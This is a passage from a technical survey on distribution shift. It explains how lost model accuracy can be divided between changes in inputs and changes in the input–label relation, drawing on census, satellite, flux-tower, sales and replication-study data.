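In the first test, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicted whether a person had a job. Its accuracy was 70% on fresh data from West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. DISDE attributed about three quarters of the loss to the relation term, with a standard error of about 1 point. The first term was within about one standard error of zero.

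When the researchers added education as a feature and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. This fits the diagnosis, but education would help to predict employment even without a shift, so part of the gain may be unrelated to the shift.

The next two tests used training samples with too many young people, whose employment is easier to predict because most are still in school. When the training data included nobody over 25, nearly all the loss fell into the third term. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. In the milder test, the training data included every age, and reweighting the data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The third term was still more than twice the first, so comparing the two would have favored collecting more data, the more expensive remedy.

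The satellite test used FMoW, a WILDS dataset for classifying land or building use. The training images date from before 2013, and the held-out images date from 2016 or later and cover a different mix of regions. Cai and colleagues compared ordinary training with DANN, which learns features that a domain classifier can't tell apart. They used each network's features in place of x.

DANN reduced the two input terms from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the relation term rose from about zero to 5.3, and held-out accuracy was no better. Both networks received the same images with the same labels, so p(y|x) for the images themselves can't explain the difference. DANN's features apparently merged images that needed different labels in the two periods. Zhao and colleagues give an example of this danger, in which making two domains look alike reversed the labels.

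### How often the relation is to blame

Liu and colleagues applied DISDE on a larger scale in WhyShift, a benchmark built from five tabular datasets. Three come from the American Community Survey (ACS), a US census survey, and are used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has recently moved, or has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict the severity of traffic accidents and whether a taxi ride takes more than 30 minutes. The domains are mostly states or cities.

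The researchers trained 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations and examined seven settings in detail. They divided the lost accuracy using the best XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. The last column shows how well a straight line predicts held-out accuracy from training-domain accuracy across all configurations.

| Setting | Lost accuracy (points) | Share due to relation | R² |
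|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

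In most pairs of domains where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, relation changes explained most of the loss. Liu and colleagues put that share of pairs at 80% in their introduction and at 87.2% later, and both times they give the number of pairs as 169. But 169 is the total number of pairs in all six natural settings, and no whole number of pairs out of 169 rounds to 87.2%, so the percentages probably describe a smaller group.

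By either figure, relation changes caused most of the large losses in these data. The count leaves out covariate shifts that did little harm, so it doesn't show that relation changes are more common than covariate shifts. The relation term also includes changes in how common each label is, as the kidney example showed. Liu and colleagues again point to missing features, such as economic and political conditions that differ between states.

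They argue that popular benchmarks hide the problem. On five of these benchmarks, they trained a model on the largest demographic group and tested it on the smallest. Its error was only slightly higher than that of the best model fitted to the smallest group, so the relation between features and labels was largely the same in both groups.

The kind of shift also affected which methods did well. Where covariate shift dominated, the models that were more accurate in training were usually more accurate in the held-out domain. Where relation changes dominated, this link was weaker and the ranking of methods varied from setting to setting. But the link did not weaken steadily as the share of lost accuracy attributed to relation changes grew, since its R² is higher in the taxi setting, where the share is 100%, than in the four settings with shares of 60% to 89%. The seven settings were hand-picked,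 so they support only the broad contrast between settings dominated by covariate shift and those dominated by relation changes.

Tree ensembles such as XGBoost were competitive in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy as other methods when the domain changed, so their advantage may come simply from fitting the training domain better. Methods that train for the worst case among distributions close to the training distribution did well in some settings and poorly in others. In the shift from California to Puerto Rico, both kinds of method improved considerably when the researchers used labeled data from Puerto Rico to choose hyperparameters.

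### Finding where the relation changed

A relation term is a single average, and it doesn't show which inputs are responsible. Liu and colleagues look for them in four steps:

1. Train a domain classifier and compute the DISDE weights.
2. Fit one model to the weighted training data and another to the weighted held-out data, which gives two predictions, f_p(x) and f_q(x).
3. Fit a shallow decision tree that predicts |f_p(x) − f_q(x)| from x.
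4. Report the branches of the tree where the predicted difference is above a chosen threshold.

The weights concentrate both models on inputs that the two domains share, so extrapolation matters less. Running the method on two random halves of the training data would give a baseline.

For income in California and Puerto Rico, the tree picked out college-educated people who worked roughly full-time in fields such as management, business, law and education. The researchers then added 250 labeled examples from Puerto Rico to the training data, and accuracy improved more when the examples came from this group than when they were chosen at random.

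The occupations also suggested a missing feature, because such jobs depend on communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish. When Liu and colleagues added English proficiency from the same survey, the accuracy loss fell from about 10 points to about 2. The feature made no significant difference for a move from California to South Dakota, so it didn't make the model robust in general.

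### Using a language model to fill in what is missing

In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model's general knowledge could stand in for missing features. They wrote each table row as text in the form "The [feature name] is [value]", used a language model to turn the text into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and trained a small neural network on the embeddings. For each of the three ACS tasks, they paired each of 51 training domains with 50 held-out domains, for a total of 7,650 shifts.

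The table shows how often the embedding method was the best method, counting only shifts where the best method was more than one percentage point better than the second best. Fine-tuning means further training on 32 labeled examples from the held-out domain.

| Task | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Change of address | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

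The version without fine-tuning still used 32 held-out labels to choose its settings, so neither column shows what would happen in a domain with no labels. To check whether fine-tuning was a good use of scarce labels, the researchers also compared two ways of using 64 of them. On two of the three tasks, fine-tuning on 32 and choosing settings with the other 32 beat choosing settings with all 64.

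For public insurance, fine-tuning added 1.2 points on average across all 2,550 shifts, and 5.4 points across the 500 shifts with the largest relation terms. The relation term may therefore help decide where labels are worth collecting. However, a model that has lost more accuracy also has more to regain, and this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the relation term from that of the total loss.

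### Shapley values and subgroups

Another way to divide the lost accuracy among shifts is to apply them one at a time and average each shift's effect over the possible orders. Zhang, Singh and colleagues do this with Shapley values in *"Why did the model fail?"* (2022), as Cai and colleagues note. The same mathematics is used to divide a prediction among features.

Consider the hospital with both older patients and the new recording rule, where the kidney model's error rises from 10% to 31%. Changing the ages first takes the error to 20% and changing the rule then takes it to 31%, so the inputs account for 10 points and the relation for 11. In the other order, the new rule takes the error to 17%, and the older patients account for the remaining 14 points. If V(a, b) is the error with inputs from a and labels that follow relation b, the Shapley share of the inputs is

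½ [V(q, p) − V(p, p)] + ½ [V(q, q) − V(p, q)].

This gives 12 points to the inputs and 9 to the relation. DISDE gives 12.4 and 8.6, so the choice hardly matters here.

The choice between Shapley values and DISDE matters more when the domains overlap less. Shapley values require V(q, p), the error on held-out inputs with labels that follow the training relation, which is undefined if the new hospital admits children and the training hospitals did not. Even with full overlap, estimating V(q, p) from training examples requires the weights q(x)/p(x), which have no upper limit, while the DISDE weights for samples of equal size never exceed 1. Shapley values, however, extend naturally to more than two factors, such as a separate shift for each feature.

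Both methods divide up an average loss of accuracy, in which opposite changes can cancel. Suppose a new hospital has the usual age mix but diagnoses 50% of patients over 70 instead of 30%, and 0% of other patients instead of 5%. The model's error for patients over 70 rises by 20 points, but its overall error stays at 10%, so there is no loss to divide.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a framework that starts with subgroups for this reason. It first checks whether any subgroup has an unacceptably large loss of accuracy due to a shift in the inputs or in the outcome given the inputs. If one does, it looks for a shift in a specific set of variables that could explain the loss. Singh and colleagues report that, on real data, SHIFT found interpretable subgroups and led to targeted fixes that reduced the loss. Liu and colleagues' decision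 tree also finds subgroups, but it searches for differences between two fitted models, and those differences may not affect the accuracy of the model in use.

### Shift labels for eight sales tasks

Researchers can also label a shift without comparing the relation in the two domains. Lee (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight tasks from a supply-chain dataset, such as predicting an order's payment terms. The models were trained on records from before February 2020 and tested on data from after July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee mainly asked whether conformal prediction sets, designed to contain the right answer 90% of the time, still did so.

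An appendix sorts the eight shifts into "covariate (dominant)" and "covariate + concept". The table orders the tasks by change in accuracy between early-pandemic validation data and the test data. The input measure is the average Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic over the features. The label measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label frequencies, which is zero if they are identical.

| Task | Input measure | Label measure | Accuracy change (points) | Lee's label | Lost coverage (points) |
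|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 0.86 | 0.144 | −8.7 | Covariate | 10.6 |
| Sales office | 0.50 | 0.026 | −0.2 | Covariate | 0.1 |
| Sales group | 0.50 | 0.330 | +1.0 | Covariate | 71.2 |
| Payment terms | 0.50 | 0.078 | +4.0 | Covariate | 77.1 |
| Delivery terms, whole order | 0.50 | 0.085 | +7.6 | Covariate + concept | 8.5 |
| Shipping condition | 0.50 | 0.083 | +11.9 | Covariate + concept | 71.6 |
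| Shipping point | 0.86 | 0.152 | +13.1 | Covariate + concept | 18.5 |
| Delivery terms, single item | 0.86 | 0.140 | +63.4 | Covariate + concept | 11.3 |

Payment terms and shipping condition have the same input measure and nearly the same label measure, but only shipping condition has the concept label. Lee gives no rule for assigning the labels. The label measure can't be the rule, because the sales group task has by far the highest value but no concept label. Lee appears to have assigned the labels by accuracy change, since any cutoff between +4.0 and +7.6 points reproduces all eight.

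Accuracy can't support this inference, because covariate shift alone can change it, as it did in the retirement town. The direction of the change is also odd. By Lee's definition, a positive number means that accuracy rose, so the four tasks given the concept label are the ones where accuracy improved most. The label measure doesn't help either, because it compares p(y), not p(y|x).

The labels are also poor predictors of how much coverage a task loses. Payment terms had no concept label and lost 77 points of coverage, while delivery terms for the whole order had one and lost 8.5. Standard shift detectors flagged a shift in all eight tasks, but their scores were almost unrelated to the lost coverage.

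A proper test would compare labels at inputs that occur in both periods, but it's unclear from Lee's figures whether there are any. Three of the six features in the order-level tasks have a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 1.0, which Lee interprets as no overlap between training and test values. If so, the shared distribution is empty and DISDE can't attribute any loss to a change in the relation between inputs and labels. But for one of these features, the sales organization code, Lee also reports that 61% of the distinct values in the combined data occur in both training and test. These two figures can't both be right, and the error has to be found before trying to divide the loss.

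## Field data from many sites

We need to measure both shifts across many sites to learn whether domains with unusual inputs also tend to have an unusual relation between inputs and labels. One project in ecology and one in social psychology have enough sites to try this, and their results seem at first to disagree.

### Two diagnostics at 207 towers

*FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 207 towers that measure how ecosystems exchange carbon and water with the air. Researchers want global maps of these exchanges, or fluxes, so they train models on the tower data and predict the fluxes everywhere else. The benchmark has hourly data from 2015 to 2022 on three fluxes: evapotranspiration (water leaving soil and plants), gross primary productivity (carbon taken up by photosynthesis) and net ecosystem exchange (the net gain or loss of carbon). Predicting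 each flux is a separate task with the same 13 inputs, such as air temperature, sunlight, vegetation type and satellite measures of greenness. The inputs exclude soil properties and the plants below the canopy, which also affect the fluxes, because global data on them are incomplete.

The benchmark holds out data in three ways. In the later-years scenario, models train on 2015–2018 and predict 2019–2022 at the same sites. In the random-sites scenario, the test data come from 40 sites drawn at random. In the hottest-sites scenario, they come from the 40 sites with the highest average annual temperature.

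To measure input shift, Fries and colleagues train a domain classifier on half of the hourly observations and report its balanced accuracy on the other half. Balanced accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracy on inputs from the training domains and its accuracy on inputs from the held-out domain, so guessing gives 50%. In the kidney example, the best classifier assigns every patient over 70 to the retirement town. It correctly classifies 60% of the town's patients and 80% of the training patients, so its balanced accuracy is 70%.

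To measure relation shift, they fit a model to part of the training data and compute its root-mean-square error (RMSE) on training data it has not seen. They then compute its RMSE on the test data, giving each test example the weight

w(x) = (1 − s(x)) / s(x),

where s(x) is the domain classifier's output, as before. The weights make the test inputs resemble the training inputs. If the relation is unchanged and the weights are accurate, the two errors should be about equal, so a rise in error suggests that the relation has changed. The method ignores test inputs with s(x) of 0.9 or more, because the training data hardly cover them, and caps the largest weights.

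The table gives the rise in error as a percentage. The figures in parentheses come from a second version, which weights both datasets to match the shared input distribution of Cai and colleagues.

| Scenario | Input shift | Evapotranspiration | Primary productivity | Net exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later years | Smallest | 14.1 (13.5) | 13.5 (12.0) | 9.1 (7.7) |
| Random sites | Middle | 7.5 (5.8) | 16.6 (11.2) | 9.2 (4.7) |
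| Hottest sites | Largest | 21.1 (17.3) | 2.4 (8.0) | 3.2 (7.0) |

Input shift increases from row to row, but relation shift doesn't follow that order for any flux. The hottest sites have the largest relation shift for evapotranspiration but, in the main version, the smallest for the two carbon fluxes. With the shared distribution, the hottest sites have the second-largest relation shift for net exchange instead of the smallest.

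The random sites are the natural baseline for both diagnostics because 40 sites drawn at random are exchangeable with the rest. Their scores show how much an ordinary group of new sites differs from the others. Against this baseline, the relation at the hottest sites is unusual for evapotranspiration, where the rise in error is almost three times the baseline rise, but not for primary productivity. The comparison is rough because it uses a single draw of 40 sites. Fries and colleagues report standard deviations that are all below one percentage point, but these come from repeatedly splitting the observations, so they don't measure how much the scores would change with a different 40 sites.

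The baseline is also necessary because neither diagnostic would be zero for ordinary new sites. The domain classifier is trained and tested on different hours from the same sites, so it can learn to recognize individual sites from their vegetation and satellite readings. It could then separate 40 random sites from the rest even if their climates were alike. Recognizing sites doesn't help it in the later-years scenario, which may explain part of the increase in input shift between the first two rows. Similarly, the training error in the relation diagnostic comes from sites the model was trained on, while the test error in the second and third rows comes from new sites.

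At the hottest sites, the weights are largest for hours when conditions resemble those at cooler sites. The small rise of 2.4% for primary productivity therefore reflects hot sites in fairly ordinary weather. It is not affected by the hours that the training data don't cover, which are the main reason to worry about hot sites.

### Which diagnostic follows the errors

For evapotranspiration, the best model's median hourly error rises from 0.039 mm of water per hour in later years to 0.047 at random sites and 0.056 at the hottest sites. Input shift increases in the same order. For primary productivity, however, the error is lower at the hottest sites than at random sites.

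Raw errors are hard to compare between scenarios because a flux that varies less is easier to predict. Fries and colleagues acknowledge that RMSE doesn't fully account for this. As a simple correction, the table shows in parentheses the ratio of XGBoost's median error to that of a constant prediction, which the benchmark also reports.

| Flux | Later years | Random sites | Hottest sites |
|---|---|---|---|
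| Evapotranspiration | 4.0 (43%) | 4.7 (49%) | 5.6 (51%) |
| Primary productivity | 2.4 (39%) | 3.5 (51%) | 3.0 (56%) |
| Net exchange | 2.3 (43%) | 3.0 (48%) | 2.9 (58%) |

Error relative to a constant prediction follows the order of input shift for all three fluxes, although the last step for evapotranspiration is within rounding error. The relation diagnostic doesn't predict this order, which is less surprising given that it is designed to leave out errors on inputs that are rare in training. With only three scenarios, and with fluxes measured at the same towers, the agreement between error and input shift could be a coincidence.

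Knowing the kind of shift didn't help much in choosing a training method. Fries and colleagues tested GroupDRO, MMD and CORAL, three methods designed for new domains. CORAL aligns the correlations between features across domains. They scored each method by how much it reduced error relative to linear regression, averaged over scenarios and time scales. For the 90th percentile of site errors in evapotranspiration, CORAL and an ordinary neural network both scored 0.17, about as well as XGBoost at 0.16. GroupDRO scored 0.02, although it is meant to reduce error in the worst domains, and MMD scored −0.25.

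The kind of shift probably does not explain the result for MMD. In the later-years scenario, where input shift is smallest, its median error for evapotranspiration was 9.3, the same as for the constant prediction, so it may have failed to learn. It had the highest score of all the methods on median errors for primary productivity.

### 680 replications at 65 sites

*Beyond reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2025) studies the two shifts in social-science experiments that many laboratories repeated. The data come from 29 populations in the Pipeline project and 36 sites in Many Labs 1, and comprise 680 studies of 25 hypotheses on subjects such as moral judgment and the framing of gains and losses. Within each project, the laboratories followed the same protocol as closely as they could. The covariates include age, gender, education, income and political ideology.

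Most of the studies estimate the average effect of a treatment, such as reading one version of a story instead of another. If T is 1 for treated participants and 0 for the others, and π is the probability of treatment, we can define

φ = TY/π − (1 − T)Y/(1 − π).

When half the participants receive the treatment, φ is 2Y for them and −2Y for everyone else, so its average is the difference between the group means. For studies that estimate an average outcome, φ is Y.

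Suppose we know everything about a source site p but only the covariates at a target site q. Let φ_p(x) and φ_q(x) be the average of φ at x in each. The difference between the sites is then

E_q[φ] − E_p[φ] = (E_q[φ_p(x)] − E_p[φ_p(x)]) + E_q[φ_q(x) − φ_p(x)].

The first term is the change we would expect from the new mix of participants. The second is the change in the relation, averaged over the target site's participants.

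Most methods for generalizing experiments assume that the second term is zero. To test this, Jin and colleagues used one site in each pair to predict the estimate at the other, and counted how often a 95% prediction interval contained the actual estimate. They adjusted for the covariates in two ways. Entropy balancing weights the source participants so that their average characteristics match those at the target site, and a doubly robust estimator combines weighting with a model of the outcome.

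| Assumption | How often the 95% interval was right | Width |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Less than 95% | Too narrow |
| Only the covariates shift | Less than 95%, sometimes worse than assuming no shift | Too narrow |
| Standardized relation shift is at most as large as input shift | At least 95% for most hypotheses | Moderate |
| Ratio of the two shifts is similar to that for other hypotheses at the same sites | Close to 95% | Moderate |
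| Worst case within a limit on the relation shift | At least 95% | Very wide |

Adjusting for covariates could make the intervals less reliable because it corrected little and underestimated the remaining uncertainty. Jin and colleagues set the limit for the worst-case intervals using shifts they had observed between the same sites. This gave those intervals an unrealistic advantage, since a researcher facing a new site couldn't do the same.

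### Measuring both shifts on one scale

The third row of the table depends on how we standardize the two shifts. Jin and colleagues measure relation shift by

t_Y|X = E_q[φ − φ_p(x)] / sd_p(φ − φ_p(x)).

This is the average amount by which the source relation misses at the target site, in units of the scatter around that relation at the source site. For input shift, they use

t_X = √( (1/L) Σ_l (E_q[x_l] − E_p[x_l])² / Var_p(x_l) ),

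where the sum runs over L uncorrelated covariates. Roughly, t_X is how far the average covariate has moved, in standard deviations. They considered dividing the first term of the decomposition by the standard deviation of φ_p(x) instead. But if the covariates barely predict the effect, that standard deviation is close to zero and the ratio becomes unstable.

On these scales, t_X was larger than the absolute value of t_Y|X for most pairs of sites. Relation shifts also tended to be larger where input shifts were larger, for example when comparing a US site with a foreign one. Knowing only the covariates at a new site, we can therefore put a plausible range on its average outcome or effect:

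E_q[φ_p(x)] ± t_X · sd_p(φ − φ_p(x)).

Earlier studies had concluded that relation shift was larger than covariate shift. Jin and colleagues cite one by Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues, in which changes in covariates explained less than 10% of the differences between sites in welfare-to-work experiments. Standardization can reconcile the findings, because a relation shift that is small in standard deviations can still account for most of the difference between sites. For example, if the covariates explain 4% of the variance of φ, the scatter around the relation has a standard deviation about 4.9 times that of φ_p(x). If both parts shift by 0.1 of their own standard deviations, the relation contributes about 4.9 times as much to the difference as the covariates do.

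### Why random perturbations produce this pattern

Jin and colleagues explain the finding with a model in which many small chance events make one site's population slightly different from another's. Let U be everything unrecorded that affects the outcome. They divide the combinations of X and U into M cells that are equally likely at the source site. To create the target site, they multiply the probability of each cell m by an independent random weight W_m with mean 1, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

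Now take any quantity ψ, with average ψ_m in cell m and overall average ψ̄. For large M, its average changes by approximately

E_q[ψ] − E_p[ψ] ≈ (1/M) Σ_m (W_m − 1)(ψ_m − ψ̄).

Because the weights are independent, this change has mean zero and variance δ² Var(ψ_m), where δ² = Var(W)/M measures the strength of the perturbation. The same δ applies to every quantity because the weights don't perturb any direction more than another.

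If ψ is a covariate, its standardized shift has variance δ². If ψ is φ − φ_p(x), the numerator of t_Y|X, its standardized shift has variance Rδ², where R is the share of the variance of ψ that X and U account for. R is at most 1, and in an experiment it can be much smaller because part of the variation in φ comes from the random assignment of treatment, which is the same at every site. Sampling n_p and n_q participants adds 1/n_p + 1/n_q to both variances. The standardized relation shift therefore tends to be no larger than the standardized shift of a covariate.

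With many covariates, t_X averages out to roughly √(1/n_p + 1/n_q + δ²), while the relation shift, t_Y|X, is a single draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(1/n_p + 1/n_q + Rδ²). In this model, t_X is therefore closer to a standard deviation for the relation shift than to a strict upper bound. When R is 1, the relation shift exceeds t_X about 32% of the time. When R is 0.2 and δ is 0.1, it exceeds t_X about 20% of the time with 200 participants per site and about 6% with 2,000.

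The bound held more often in the replication data than the model guarantees. For most hypotheses, the range ±t_X covered the target estimate at least 95% of the time, which implies that the typical relation shift was about half of t_X. Jin and colleagues also suggest scaling the range by 0.75 times a normal quantile, which gives ±1.47 t_X at the 95% level.

A wider range is advisable for an ordinary prediction task. Such a task has no random treatment, so φ is just the label, and R is 1 if X and U together determine the label. Under the model, the range is then about ±2 t_X, even with many covariates.

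Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, show that the same kind of model predicts larger relation shifts for rare inputs. For a group A of inputs with probability P(A), the average label shifts by an amount with standard deviation

δ · sd(Y|A) / √P(A).

If δ is 0.1, this is 0.1 standard deviations of the label for the whole population but 0.5 for a group that makes up 4% of it. A range for a site's average outcome can therefore be far too narrow for a small group of patients.

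Jeong and Rothenhäusler studied gene activity in 44 human tissues, treating each tissue as a domain. For 1,000 random pairs of genes, they measured how strongly the two genes vary together. In some tissues, these values rose and fell together (R² = 0.71 in one comparison), while in others they were almost unrelated (R² = 0.02). The model allows the perturbations of different domains to be correlated to any degree, so both patterns are consistent with it but don't test it severely.

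### When the shift is not random

Jin and colleagues limit their interpretation to sites that are meant to do the same thing and differ by accident. They don't expect it to hold when researchers change the experimental materials or who takes part, for example by recruiting students at one site and middle-aged people at another.

The kidney example shows how the bound can fail. The age feature has a standard deviation of 0.4 in the training hospitals, and diagnoses vary around their age-specific rates with a standard deviation of 0.28.

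| New hospital | Standardized input shift | Standardized relation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Older patients | 1.00 | 0 |
| New recording rule | 0 | 0.25 |
| More disease (label shift) | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The retirement town satisfies the bound, but the resulting range is too wide to be useful because the diagnosis rate could be up to 28 percentage points above or below the expected 20%. The bound fails in the other two hospitals, where a single cause changed the relation and left the ages nearly or entirely unchanged. It would also fail if a researcher recruited participants to match the source site's covariates, because input shift would then be zero by design even if unrecorded variables differed.

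Jin and colleagues checked one departure from their assumptions, using 13 online and offline panels that other researchers had deliberately chosen to be diverse. The bound held for most pairs, by a wider margin than before. They suggest that the organizers diversified what they could observe, which increased input shift more than relation shift. Selecting for diversity in this way makes the bound conservative, but it fails when sites are matched on covariates.

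Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, separate the deliberate part of a shift from the accidental part. In their model,

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = w(x_D) · W_j / W̄.

Here w(x_D) is a fixed reweighting of some of the covariates, such as a hospital's specialization in older patients, and W̄ is the average weight. Each random weight W_j applies to one small cell of inputs and outcomes. Only the random part carries information about relation shift. In the retirement town, we should therefore remove the difference in age first and estimate δ from the differences that remain in the other covariates.

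The two parts also need different corrections. Reweighting suits the fixed part, but it fits noise in the random part, where pooling data from the two sites works better. In tests on one Pipeline hypothesis, one of the diverse panels, and US census data with Oregon as the target, methods based on this idea had lower error than standard covariate adjustment, and their prediction intervals contained the target estimate more often. Outcomes at the target sites were available for checking, so these results give some support to using covariates to estimate the strength of a hidden shift.

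### Do the two studies conflict?

In the tower data, relation shift can fall while input shift rises. In the replication data, input shift seems to set an upper limit on relation shift. These findings are compatible, because relation shift can fall even as its upper limit rises. Some tension remains, because relation shift still tended to be larger in the replications when input shift was larger.

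The studies also measure relation shift differently. Jin and colleagues average signed differences, so opposite changes can cancel, while Fries and colleagues average squared errors. Suppose labels at a new site rise by one standard deviation of the noise for half the inputs and fall by the same amount for the other half. The relation shift t_Y|X is zero, but the RMSE rises by 41%. Noisier measurements would also raise the RMSE without changing the average signed difference.

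Their input scores can disagree too. If one of 13 uncorrelated normal inputs shifts by three standard deviations and the others don't change, t_X is only 0.83, but a domain classifier can reach a balanced accuracy of 93%. Larger shifts keep increasing t_X but can raise the accuracy by at most seven percentage points. We therefore can't apply the bound from the replications to the towers' classifier accuracies.

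The choice of sites probably matters most. Fries and colleagues used an input to select the hottest sites, so the shift was deliberate. Their random sites are closer to the replication setting, but a tower's hidden variables behave differently from those of an experiment's participants. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) distinguishes variables that differ between individuals, such as age, from those that differ only between sites, such as local economic conditions. When a treatment's effect depends on site-level variables, knowing the effect perfectly at every source site is often not enough to determine it at a new one.

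Soil is largely a site-level variable. Each tower stands on one kind of soil, which affects every hour of its data. In a psychology experiment, by contrast, each site has its own mix of personalities, and a slightly different mix has a small effect on the average. A difference in soil is a single large change rather than the sum of many small random ones, so the random-perturbation model gives no reason to expect input shift to limit it.

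We could determine whether the bound holds for the tower data by computing t_X and t_Y|X for each of the 207 towers against the others and counting how often t_Y|X exceeds t_X. We can't use the three scenarios for this, because each combines many test sites into a single score.

### When an input score can stand in for a label score

Unlabeled inputs cannot rule out a change in how the inputs relate to the labels, so using t_X as a substitute requires assumptions about how the sites came to differ. The substitution is most reasonable when the sites use the same definitions and procedures, their differences have many small causes, and the hidden variables probably vary about as much as the recorded ones. A group of similar hospitals with a common record system might meet these conditions, but a hospital that has just changed its diagnostic rules would not, nor would a site chosen because its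 recorded variables match those of the other sites.

If some sites have labels, we can check the relationship between the two shifts instead of assuming it. For each labeled site, we compute the ratio of |t_Y|X| to t_X against the other sites, refitting the relation each time. As in the rank test, the largest ratio among 19 labeled sites is roughly a 95% upper limit on the ratio for a new site that is exchangeable with them. Multiplying it by the new site's t_X gives an upper limit on the size of that site's relation shift. Comparing more pairs of sites does not replace sampling more sites. The 29 Pipeline populations form up to 812 ordered pairs for each hypothesis, but every population appears in many of them, so the pairs carry much less information than 812 independent comparisons.

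The result is a range for the average label, not for the model's error rate. It is narrow enough to be useful only when the input shift is small. In the kidney example, the range for a hospital with a t_X of 0.1 is about ±3 percentage points if the ratio is 1, or ±6 if the ratio is 2.
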